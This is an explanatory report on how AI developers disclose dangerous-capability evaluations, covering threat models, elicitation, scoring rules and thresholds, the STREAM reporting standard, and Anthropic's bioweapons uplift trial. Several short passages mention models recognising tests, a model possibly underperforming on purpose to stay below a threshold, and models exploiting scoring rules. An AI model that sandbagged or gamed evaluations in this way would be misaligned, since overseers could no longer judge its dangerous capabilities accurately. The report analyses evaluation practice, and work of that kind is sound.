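# What developers disclose about tests for catastrophic AI capabilities: scenarios, scoring and thresholds

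## The parts of a dangerous-capability test and what disclosing each one reveals

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could do, or help a person do, something that contributes to a catastrophe. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests before they release a new model. The tests mostly concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The companies publish the results in a report, usually called a system card or model card, that comes out with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has separate chapters on capabilities, threat modeling and safeguards. When a company claims that a model is safe to release, the test results make up much of its evidence.

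Developers have to test a new model to find out what it can do, because its abilities come from training and are not designed one by one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the harmful acts, try to get the model to do those tasks, and, if it succeeds, trigger an action such as holding back the release. If they cannot get the model to do the tasks, developers conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and can be released. This conclusion is less certain than the one drawn from success, because a model that has the ability can still fail a weak test.

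What a developer does after a test depends on rules it wrote beforehand. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that developers name in their safety frameworks the capabilities they would find intolerable without safeguards, and then test whether a model has one of them. In practice, the outcome is rarely a plain yes or no. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one, which would be CB-2. Anthropic then released the same model twice, as Fable for general use, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos for vetted users, with looser safeguards.

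OpenAI took a similar course in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models reached the level the company calls Critical in cybersecurity, and it released them with tighter default restrictions. OpenAI accepted that they would be less useful than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted security work.

### The parts, one by one

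Every test starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, by what route, and what help they would need from the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, invented one to show how much detail is useful. In their example, a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen, and its main obstacle is skilled laboratory technique. These details show readers why the developer tests advice on failed experiments, and that the test has little bearing on a state laboratory staffed by virologists. But a complete threat model also shows attackers a route to causing harm and the obstacles they would face. The guidelines in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore restrict fully specified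 threat models to trusted contacts. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except for anything that would alert attackers to new routes.

The scenario is the situation and task that a test gives the model or the people using it. It may be a quiz on one difficult step, or a trial in which novices work through a whole sequence of steps, some with the model and some without. Such a trial measures uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with other resources alone, such as the internet. Disclosing the scenario shows outsiders how closely the test resembles real-world conditions. For example, Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts in one of OpenAI's tests, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The test used flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between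 June and August 2026. That detail is essential to interpreting the figures, because exploiting a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, which the security firm Irregular tested separately.

A detailed scenario can also end up in the training data of later models and help them recognize the test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how a model behaves. OpenAI has seen more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra.

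Items are the individual questions or tasks in a test. The number of items gives a reader some idea of how much the score depends on chance, and one typical item often shows the difficulty better than a long description. McCaslin and colleagues accept an example with the hazardous parts blacked out if the developer states whether it is representative. But publishing the complete set could let an attacker learn from the answers and let a developer train a model on them, on purpose or by accident.

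Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Without good elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times, so the first result greatly understated its ability. Readers therefore need to know how testers elicited the model's abilities, and also whether its safeguards were on, because a refusal can look like inability. But a good account of elicitation would also help attackers get more out of the model, and rivals could copy the tools. The experts the Frontier Model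 Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish this information. One compromise they considered was to publish only the general approach and the hours of effort.

The scoring rule turns answers or runs into a score. It also sets how partial credit works, how many attempts are allowed and what happens when a model cheats. The choice of scorer, which may be a person, a program or another model, matters too. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models acting as scorers favor models of their own family. They also warn that different scoring methods can produce radically different scores, which leaves room to choose the method with the most flattering result. Disclosing a rule such as "one point for each correct step" gives an attacker almost nothing, but disclosing the answer key can be as hazardous as disclosing the questions. The developer or the model could exploit the rule by working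 toward the score at the expense of the task.

A threshold is the score or finding at which the developer treats a capability as present or absent. A rule-out threshold is a score below which the developer concludes the capability is absent. Omitting it from a model report can frustrate even a sympathetic reader. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of his reviews of model reports, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its newest model fell short of CB-2, but he could not tell what higher number would have changed the decision. Readers also need to know when a threshold was set, because a developer that has already seen the score can put the threshold wherever it likes. Developers also change their thresholds. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Publishing a threshold carries a risk, since a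 developer could tune a model to land just below it, and a model with access to the number could underperform on purpose.

Readers see the result first, and it depends on all the parts of the test described above. Customers and competitors will read it as a ranking, and an attacker may learn from it which model is worth trying to misuse.

### Fifty questions, one set of answers

An invented example shows how much can depend on a single missing detail. A developer tests whether a model can correct faulty laboratory protocols. The test has 50 questions with four parts each, and the model gets 170 of the 200 parts right, or 85%. The developer's rule-out threshold is 60%.

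Suppose a model gets 85% of the parts right on a test made up of four-part questions. With partial credit it scores 85%, and the developer cannot rule the capability out. If a question counts only when all four parts are right, and errors are independent of one another, the same answers score 0.85 to the fourth power, or about 52%, and the developer declares the capability absent. Either rule is defensible, because one wrong step can ruin an experiment, but a user with some training might spot the one wrong step in four. If the developer keeps the all-or-nothing rule but counts the better of two attempts at each question, it again cannot rule the capability out, provided the attempts are also independent.

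| Scoring rule | Score | Verdict with a 60% rule-out threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, one attempt | 85% | Not ruled out |
| All-or-nothing, one attempt | about 52% | Ruled out |
| All-or-nothing, better of two attempts | about 77% | Not ruled out |

A reader who sees only "85% of parts correct" cannot calculate how many questions the model got fully correct. Its 30 errors could fall in 30 different questions, leaving 20 (40%) fully correct, or in only eight, leaving 42 (84%). Real errors probably cluster to some degree, because a hard question tends to be hard throughout, but nobody outside the developer can tell how much.

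The threshold has to use the same scoring rule as the model's score. In one of their examples, McCaslin and colleagues base a threshold of 60% on the performance of science undergraduates. Suppose the invented developer did the same, and its undergraduates got 60% of the *parts* right. If their errors were independent, they would get only about 13% (0.6 to the fourth power) under all-or-nothing scoring. A developer who compared the model's all-or-nothing score of 52% with the 60% threshold would place the model below undergraduates whom it beats under either rule. The 52% is also not clearly below 60%, because with only 50 questions, treated as a sample of all the questions one might have asked, it has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

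OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists two tests that raise this problem, a virology test with several correct options per question and a laboratory test with open-ended answers. Both formats allow partial credit. A few sentences explaining the scoring rule and the origin of the threshold would resolve the problem without disclosing any biology.

### Interpreting, repeating and verifying

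How much an outsider needs depends on what the outsider wants to do.

To work out what a result implies about danger, a reader needs an outline of the threat model, a typical question, the scoring rule, a fair summary of the elicitation, the threshold, and the result with some measure of its uncertainty. The other 49 questions would add little. Length alone does not help either. Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model ran to 217 pages, yet Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained of "scores and results where I had no way to tell what they meant".

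Repeating a test means running it again to see whether the score comes out the same. This requires every item, the answer key, the scorer's instructions, the elicitation tools and access to the same version of the model. It does not require the threshold, because a tester can rerun a test without knowing which score would have caused alarm. Small changes to a test matter. OpenAI's open-ended laboratory test adapts ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test, so someone with only the published version would be running a different test. Access to the model is often the harder problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) stresses that evaluators need lasting access to the same model, even after the developer has moved on to a newer one. Developers also test variants without safeguards, which they do not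 offer to the public.

Verifying a test means checking that the developer ran it as described. A verifier needs the logs of every run, dated records of the threshold and proof of which model version the testers used. Publishing all 50 questions is not enough, because the developer could still have run the test five times and reported the most convenient score, or moved the threshold afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions data and testing for its diesel cars. Even a full and accurate description of a test would not expose that kind of fraud. Repeating the test gives only indirect evidence, since a different score may just reflect an update to the model.

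One trusted party can verify on everyone else's behalf by inspecting the records in confidence and signing an attestation, which confirms that it saw the withheld details and reports what it found. This lets the test questions stay secret, but the public has to trust the signatory.

### Reasons for withholding, and the possible audiences

Five reasons for withholding test details will recur. An information hazard is a risk created by the spread of true information, such as a weapon-related answer. The Frontier Model Forum adds "attention hazards", which arise when a report merely draws attention to a way of misusing models.

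Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, which makes the model's score misleading. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that the more of a test is public, the harder it is to show that nobody trained a model on it. Testers therefore keep some items unpublished, known as a held-out set. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes the results and methods of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the items private for this reason.

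Gaming means deliberately seeking a convenient score, whether by a developer who tunes a model to the test or by a model that exploits the scoring or hides its ability. Trade secrets are details of training data, tools or model design that competitors could copy. State secrecy covers information governments have classified, including much of what is known about weapons and the abilities of hostile states. Any of these concerns can be sincere or a pretext for withholding information, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that exceptions for information hazards may become "a cover for selective opacity".

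Whether a reason for disclosing or withholding information holds depends on who would receive it. A developer cannot publish information to researchers, journalists and customers without also giving it to rival developers, attackers and the companies that collect web text to train the next model.

Vetted reviewers are outside experts who get access from a developer on agreed terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with its external biological filters switched off, that rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Ordinary users could not have found the weakness, because every variant with the full production safeguards refused every request.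 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving reviewers employee-like access to staff and documents as well as models.

Governments can receive material that would be unlawful or reckless to show to anyone else, and they can act on it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested matching the level of detail each government body receives to its security clearance and legal mandate. A ministry drafting rules would then not need to see the same threat model as an agency that guards against biological attack.

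## Three model reports of 2025 checked against the STREAM standard

STREAM, the reporting standard that supplied several of the examples above, lists the parts of a test that a model report should disclose. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 for developers writing model reports and outsiders reading them.

Most of the eight authors work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, at SecureBio, or at GovAI, a research organization on AI governance. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written in 2024. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and the leading AI companies, and dropped or changed criteria that looked too sensitive to publish. Five people graded two recent model reports with a nearly final version to see whether their results were similar, and the authors reworded some criteria in response.

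Earlier proposals had covered parts of what STREAM covers. McCaslin and colleagues mention Foundation Model Transparency Reports, in which developers would publish their prompting and training methods along with their results, and Audit Cards, which would record the testers' resources and any independent review. The researchers found no proposal that covered a whole test in a form developers could easily use in a model report.

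### Points and half points

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, the elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation. Every criterion has a minimum, and most also list further details. On each criterion, a model report earns 1 point if it gives the minimum and all or most of the further details, 0.5 if it gives only the minimum, and 0 if it gives less.

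On the criterion for human scorers, for example, a developer gets half a point for disclosing their qualifications and the organization they work for, and full credit if it also discloses their number and how it recruited them. A developer that writes "biologists with doctorates from a consulting firm marked the answers" gets half a point. It would get nothing for "five people from an expert network marked the answers", which discloses about as much but leaves out their qualifications.

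Graders score each test in a model report separately but apply the interpretation criteria once to the whole report. They count only what the model report contains, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find all the evidence in one place. For example, if a test's designers published human scores in their own paper, the developer gets no credit for them unless its report includes them. A developer can withhold hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party that provides an attestation.

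McCaslin and colleagues consider a model report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. They award half points to recognize incomplete efforts made in good faith.

### What has to come with a threshold

To meet STREAM's minimum requirement on threat models, a developer must state the type of attacker, the route to misuse and the model abilities that worry it. For full credit, it must also connect each test to a threat model, explain why the test is a suitable measure, and admit any large gap between the test and reality. In one of the standard's invented examples, the developer uses a virology test as a stand-in for expert laboratory advice and concedes that the test does not specifically include pathogens that have been used as weapons.

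To meet the minimum requirement on thresholds, a report must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous capability. For full credit, it must give those scores, explain why they were chosen, and state whether the developer set them before or after running the test.

STREAM uses an invented developer to illustrate how a threshold should be justified. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% will rule out a model's ability to give expert-level help with failed experiments. Science undergraduates score 60% on the test, which is multiple-choice and probably much easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench. A model that scores lower is therefore very unlikely to give expert help with the harder task. Because the test is easy, the developer treats a score above 60% as only minor evidence of the capability and does more testing.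 The developer also discloses a weakness in the test, which is that about 30% of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques that most attackers would not use.

This argument works only if the testers got the model's best performance, and it leaves open which score the developer should compare with 60%. Elsewhere in the standard, McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that averages 47.3% over repeated runs but reaches 68.8% in its best run. With better tools, more computing resources and the best of five answers, its average rises to 63.7%. They do not compare these figures with the 60% threshold, but under that threshold the ordinary average would rule the capability out, while the best run and the better-equipped average would not. A developer therefore has to say in advance which statistic and which testing conditions the threshold applies to. McCaslin and colleagues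 expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, since a single dangerous answer could do a lot of harm.

Developers run many tests, and without a rule for combining the results, they could explain away each alarming one separately. STREAM requires the developer to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. In STREAM's example, the developer will move the model to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as beating the average human expert on two or more tests or raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The developer sends the list of conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before testing. It can still change its mind afterwards, but it has to acknowledge the change.

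The threshold criterion gives a developer full credit without a stated threshold if the developer declares that the test did not contribute significantly to its safety decision. This is sensible for exploratory tests, where nobody yet knows what score would be dangerous. But a developer could also reclassify a test as unimportant after seeing an awkward result, and readers would have trouble noticing.

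### Questions, scorers and agreement

McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one sample item with an answer. Their example is a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen, the property to be changed and the laboratory steps blacked out. The redacted version tells an attacker very little, but it still shows that the model must write a long protocol, that the blacked-out steps run to about 600 words, and that the question is of middling difficulty for the test (the 54th percentile).

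The developer must also state the number of items and, if it used only part of a longer test, how it chose them. Picking the hardest items would make a model look weaker than it is.

The answer format can matter as much as the questions. On a question with five options, guessing succeeds 20% of the time if exactly one option is correct. If one or more may be correct and the model must find the exact set, there are 31 possible answers and guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. STREAM's minimum requirement therefore includes the answer format, and full credit also requires reporting any scoring details a reader would not expect and any departure from the test designers' recommended method.

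The criteria are more detailed for open-ended answers, which need a scorer. Developers have to explain who wrote the marking guide and whether anyone checked it. If people do the scoring, developers should disclose whether the scorers knew which answers came from a model, how many people marked each answer, and how they settled disagreements. In the standard's example, three experts mark every question and disagree on 23% of them. They discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes and exclude the 7% of responses on which they still disagree.

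How the excluded 7% of responses are treated can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. If the model scores 58% on the rest, and all responses count equally, its score on the full set could fall on either side of a 60% threshold, from about 54% if every excluded response is marked wrong to 61% if every one is marked right.

For full credit, the developer must also report a statistic for agreement between the scorers. The simple percentage of agreement can be misleading because scorers can agree by chance. Two scorers who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The example in the standard has an alpha of 0.81, so the scorers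 disagreed about a fifth as much as expected by chance.

If another model does the scoring, the developer has to name it, describe any changes to it and say whether anyone compared its marks with human experts' marks. The invented developer has three biologists re-mark 192 of 1,920 answers, and reports a rank correlation of about 0.8 between their marks and the model's. Rank correlation is an odd choice for a test with a threshold, because it shows only whether two scorers put the answers in the same order. A model that gave every answer ten points more than the biologists did would have a perfect rank correlation with them, but could raise a score from 55% to 65%. The average difference between the two sets of marks would be more useful.

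### Three reports from before the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies released the reports between April and June 2025, before the standard existed, so the grades show what developers disclosed without it.

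Two of the three authors independently graded most of the tests, noting the passage in the model report that supported each grade. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one did the initial grading, for lack of time. All three then met to settle disagreements, mostly by consensus and occasionally by vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finalizing the grades. All three had helped write STREAM, so the exercise does not show whether outsiders would grade the same way. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

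The three reports checked were already among the most detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or had written too little about their tests for catastrophic capabilities to allow a useful comparison, so the industry as a whole was probably less open than the results suggest.

Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria rather than 28, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives. For example, a developer that uses human scorers does not have to describe a model scorer. For 16 of the 23, at least one of the three reports satisfied the criterion at least partly for some test, and for eight of those, at least one report satisfied it fully. No report satisfied the other seven. This count is generous because it combines the best passages of three documents.

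The reporting on individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its laboratory test ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's highest count for any one test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. All three reports fell well short of the standard's pass mark.

The companies had different strengths:

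| Group of criteria | What the reports disclosed or left out |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests; no company gave a sample item |
| Construction and scoring | OpenAI explained its changes to ProtocolQA, but not what its choice of answer format meant for its virology result |
| Elicitation | Many reports gave basic information; none gave full details |
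| Model's results | Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test; OpenAI and Anthropic did not |
| Baseline | OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test; Google DeepMind did not |
| Interpretation | No company stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion |

Much of this would be easy to fix, since some of the missing information was already in the papers that introduced the tests. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts to the company's chart, which made the results look much more worrying. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others.

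Even that comparison had a flaw of the kind STREAM is meant to catch. On the virology test, the experts answered a harder version in which several options could be correct, while the model only had to pick one. Reed and colleagues acknowledged the difference in their chart's caption.

### ProtocolQA and the virology test

ProtocolQA belongs to LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from the research organization FutureHouse. When testing o3, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended answers to make the test harder and more realistic. The change also removes the chance of a lucky guess, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

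McCaslin and colleagues cited this case when they complained that developers modify published tests without clearly explaining the changes. Two months later Reed and colleagues, all of whom also co-wrote the standard, praised OpenAI for flagging the same change "very clearly". The later judgment rests on a closer reading of the o3 report and seems fairer. The change to ProtocolQA is better described as large but documented.

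OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and named this format in its report. Both models scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio tested them in its recommended format, in which a model has to find all the correct options, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier single-answer version may have reached the limit of what it could measure, so that better models no longer scored higher.

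OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. It also used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions, so the answer format may not explain the entire difference. Still, OpenAI could have added a sentence on what the simpler format might hide, to warn readers against concluding that o3 was no better than o1.

### Why the same details were missing everywhere

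Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that no report met: sample items, full elicitation details, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The missing sample items mattered most for private tests, because outsiders had no other way to see what those tests were like. Anthropic described its 33-question test on biological weapons as covering specific steps of the route to a weapon, but readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, or how detailed its answers had to be. Developers may have left out sample items for fear of helping an attacker or contaminating the test. Reed and colleagues reply that the developer can black out the sensitive parts, and that publishing one question risks much less contamination than publishing them all. This seems right, as long as the developer picks a typical question.

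Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish what they can about elicitation and give the rest to an independent party, which can confirm that the testers followed good practice.

Some developers have a more principled reason for not saying what results would have changed their minds, which is that they prefer to weigh all the evidence together. They may discover halfway through that a test is faulty, or that a surprising score has a benign explanation, and a fixed rule could then force a bad decision. But a developer with no rule can reach the same conclusion whatever the results. Reed and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, while remaining free to depart from it. OpenAI already set "indicative thresholds" internally in 2025, so publishing them would have taken little extra work.

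### A model report from November 2026

OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, published on November 17, 2026, can be used to check what has changed since the 2025 reports. The following is an informal comparison of some of its biological tests with STREAM's criteria on scoring and thresholds, not an official grade.

The clearest improvement is that OpenAI has separate sections for the tests it used to assess High biological capabilities, the tests it used to assess Critical ones, and additional "informational" assessments. Readers can see which tests bear on which decision, and this meets much of the minimum for the threshold criterion.

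OpenAI also now labels answer formats more clearly, after the confusion over o3. In the GPT-Rosalind-6 report of October 2026, it titles its virology and laboratory tests "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" and "ProtocolQA Open-Ended". These headings show that neither is a test where the model picks just one option.

Newer tests raise problems that the 2025 reports did not. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several of these tests. In one, designed by the company Sequitur Research, the model ran a simulated laboratory without further guidance. It had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results, which would take weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI writes that it does not yet have an indicative threshold for this test.

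This admission is useful because OpenAI is telling readers not to expect a verdict from the test, and implying that it has thresholds for some other tests. If OpenAI also stated that the result played no significant part in its decision, it would get full credit under STREAM for a test without a threshold. But this answer will not be satisfactory for long, because tests of whether a model can work on its own for long stretches are likely to become more important.

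Another test, Bio-Probe, measures whether a model can predict the outcome of biology experiments. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, which largely prevents contamination. For each hypothesis, the model estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. The number of results is useful to know because, with only 21, a model that guessed yes or no at random for each would get at least 13 right (62%) about one time in five.

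In the description Turner quotes, OpenAI does not give the rule that turns these probabilities into a score, though one more sentence would be enough to do so. The rule determines which ability is being measured and could reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a cautious model gives every true hypothesis a 60% chance and every false one a 40% chance. A bolder model always gives 95% or 5%, and is on the wrong side of 50% for two of the 21 hypotheses. If OpenAI counts how often a model is on the right side of 50%, the cautious model wins with 100% against about 90%. A common alternative is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis held up, 0 if it did not), where lower is better. The bolder model then wins, with about 0.09 against 0.16.

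For EUREKA-Bench, in which a model invents new methods for computational biology, OpenAI scores the accuracy of each method and separately grades its novelty. A program can check accuracy against held-out results, but novelty is a matter of judgment. Readers therefore need to know who or what grades it and how often two graders would agree, and the description Turner quotes includes neither.

It is also still hard to tell how close the model came to a higher risk level. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 at High for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz found that scores had fallen slightly on the High-level tests and made small net progress on the Critical-level ones. He doubted that the model was Critical in biology but was not confident, partly because he worried that it might be underperforming on purpose. With a published rule like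 the three-of-five example, he could at least have seen how far the scores were from the Critical threshold, though he still would not have known whether they reflected the model's full ability.

OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. It published only their overall verdict, that the model was weak at this. Withholding the details is easy to defend because they would be hazardous. But readers have only OpenAI's quotation from the experts' internal report, which is weaker evidence than a signed statement published by the experts themselves.

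OpenAI also had little time to consider the results of outside testing. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on November 13, four days before the release. It had given OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30, so the final report may have held few surprises. One STREAM criterion is that a developer states how long its safety teams had to consider the results. In the standard's example, the developer allows two weeks for discussion and releases the model ten days later.

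### Good reporting of a bad test

The main limit of STREAM is that it grades how a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could ask ten easy questions, have people with no training in biology write the answer key, and get full marks for describing this accurately. A developer with excellent tests but a two-page report would get a very low grade.

McCaslin and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted a standard that was fairly easy to use and because they had limited capacity for the first version. They also argue that outsiders need the information before they can judge a test. In the example of the ten easy questions, a biologist who read the report would see the weakness at once. They warn against using a grade directly to judge whether a model is safe.

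The choice seems right for now, because experts still disagree about how to interpret many of these tests, and grades for quality would reflect that disagreement. But companies and journalists may still treat a high grade as a certificate of safety, since "26 out of 28" is easier to repeat than an explanation of what it measures.

STREAM's first version also covers only tests made up of set questions or tasks. It does not fully cover uplift trials, even though the invented developer in the standard treats such a trial as its primary evidence and a multiple-choice test as supporting evidence. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift trials, and they provisionally advise developers to report how they defined a "novice", how they recruited participants, whether they trained them to use AI, and whether the model's safeguards were on. They also advise developers to report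 how they kept the comparison group from using AI tools at home, because such use would make the model's help look smaller than it was.

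## Anthropic's bioweapons trial and the threshold it was judged by

Uplift trials are hard to run, and few developers had published one by 2025. In July of that year, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

Anthropic described the trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025. It used the trial to help decide how strongly to protect each model. At the time, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed the ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people who had basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Opus 4 with these protections and Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 ones.

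### Two days to write a plan

The participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon, as a hypothetical attacker might. They worked in groups of eight to ten. The control group had only basic internet resources. The others also had Claude, with its safeguards removed, and could use its extended thinking and research tools. Anthropic recruited people through two contractors, Sepal AI and Mercor, but did not give the participants' qualifications. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

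| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The uplift ratio is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. All participants, including those with Opus 4, had what Anthropic calls critical failures. Anthropic's blog post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reports that the groups with Claude had substantially fewer of them.

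This trial involved no laboratory work. Anthropic had run a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign that Claude helped, but even the internet-only group did surprisingly well. Because the sample was so small and the tasks were easy, the result provides little evidence for or against uplift. Anthropic went on to co-sponsor a larger study.

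### Where 2.8 came from

Anthropic published two thresholds for the ratio. An uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic did not say how it would judge results in between. It also gave an alternative danger threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which probably means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups.

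Anthropic explains these numbers in one sentence, attributing them to its "threat analysis". Elsewhere in the card, it mentions using a probabilistic model to estimate how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, but it does not publish the model. It concedes that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real attacks, but says it used "a similar uplift threshold" to be conservative. This suggests that Anthropic worked out the numbers for real attacks and then applied them to rubric scores.

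Applying them this way made both danger thresholds impossible for any model to reach, because the control group averaged 25% and a score cannot go above 100%. Even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been only 4 and the gap between the groups only 75 points. Attack success rates can start much lower. If one attack in a thousand succeeds without a model, an uplift of 5 means that five in a thousand succeed with it.

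The threshold of 2.8 was achievable, since it required an average score of 70%. But the ratio depends on what the rubric gives credit for. If 10 of every 100 points were for easy steps that everyone got right, removing those steps would leave the Opus 4 group with 53 points out of 90 and the control group with 15, a ratio of about 3.5. The same plans would then have been well above the threshold. Deloitte updated its rubric between rounds of testing. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.53 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the new version but did not give the old figure, so readers of the card could not see how much the update had changed the result.

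Anthropic did not follow its own threshold. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, but the company considered it close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It judged that Sonnet 4, with 1.70, did not meet the ASL-3 bar. The ratio at which Anthropic would no longer rule out ASL-3 was therefore somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53, but the company did not publish it. This approach was more cautious than the published rule, but outsiders could not predict the verdict on a model with a ratio of 2.1.

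### How far the ratio could be off

The published intervals are wide. The true averages could have been as close as 50% for the Opus 4 group and 38% for the control group, a ratio of 1.3, or as far apart as 76% and 12%, a ratio of 6.3. This range includes both 2.8 and 5, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below either threshold. For Sonnet 4, the range runs from 0.8, which would mean that people did slightly worse with the model, to 4.4.

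These extremes overstate the uncertainty, because both averages are unlikely to be off by that much in opposite directions. A better estimate depends on the meaning of "±", which Anthropic did not define. It might be a 95% confidence interval for the average, or the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants differed. It is unlikely to be the standard error of the average, because with about nine people in a group, a standard error of 13 points would imply a standard deviation of about 39 points. That is possible only if nearly everyone scored close to 0% or 100%.

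The table gives rough 95% ranges under the two plausible readings, assuming nine people in each group.

| Calculation | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of the published intervals | 1.3 to 6.3 | 0.8 to 4.4 |
| "±" is a 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| "±" is a standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |

For Opus 4, the range includes 2.8 on every line, which supports Anthropic's decision not to rule the capability out. The verdict on Sonnet 4 is less certain because it depends on the meaning of "±", which Anthropic did not define. If it is a standard deviation, Sonnet 4 was below the threshold by a fair margin, but if it is a confidence interval, the trial did not quite rule out a ratio above 2.8.

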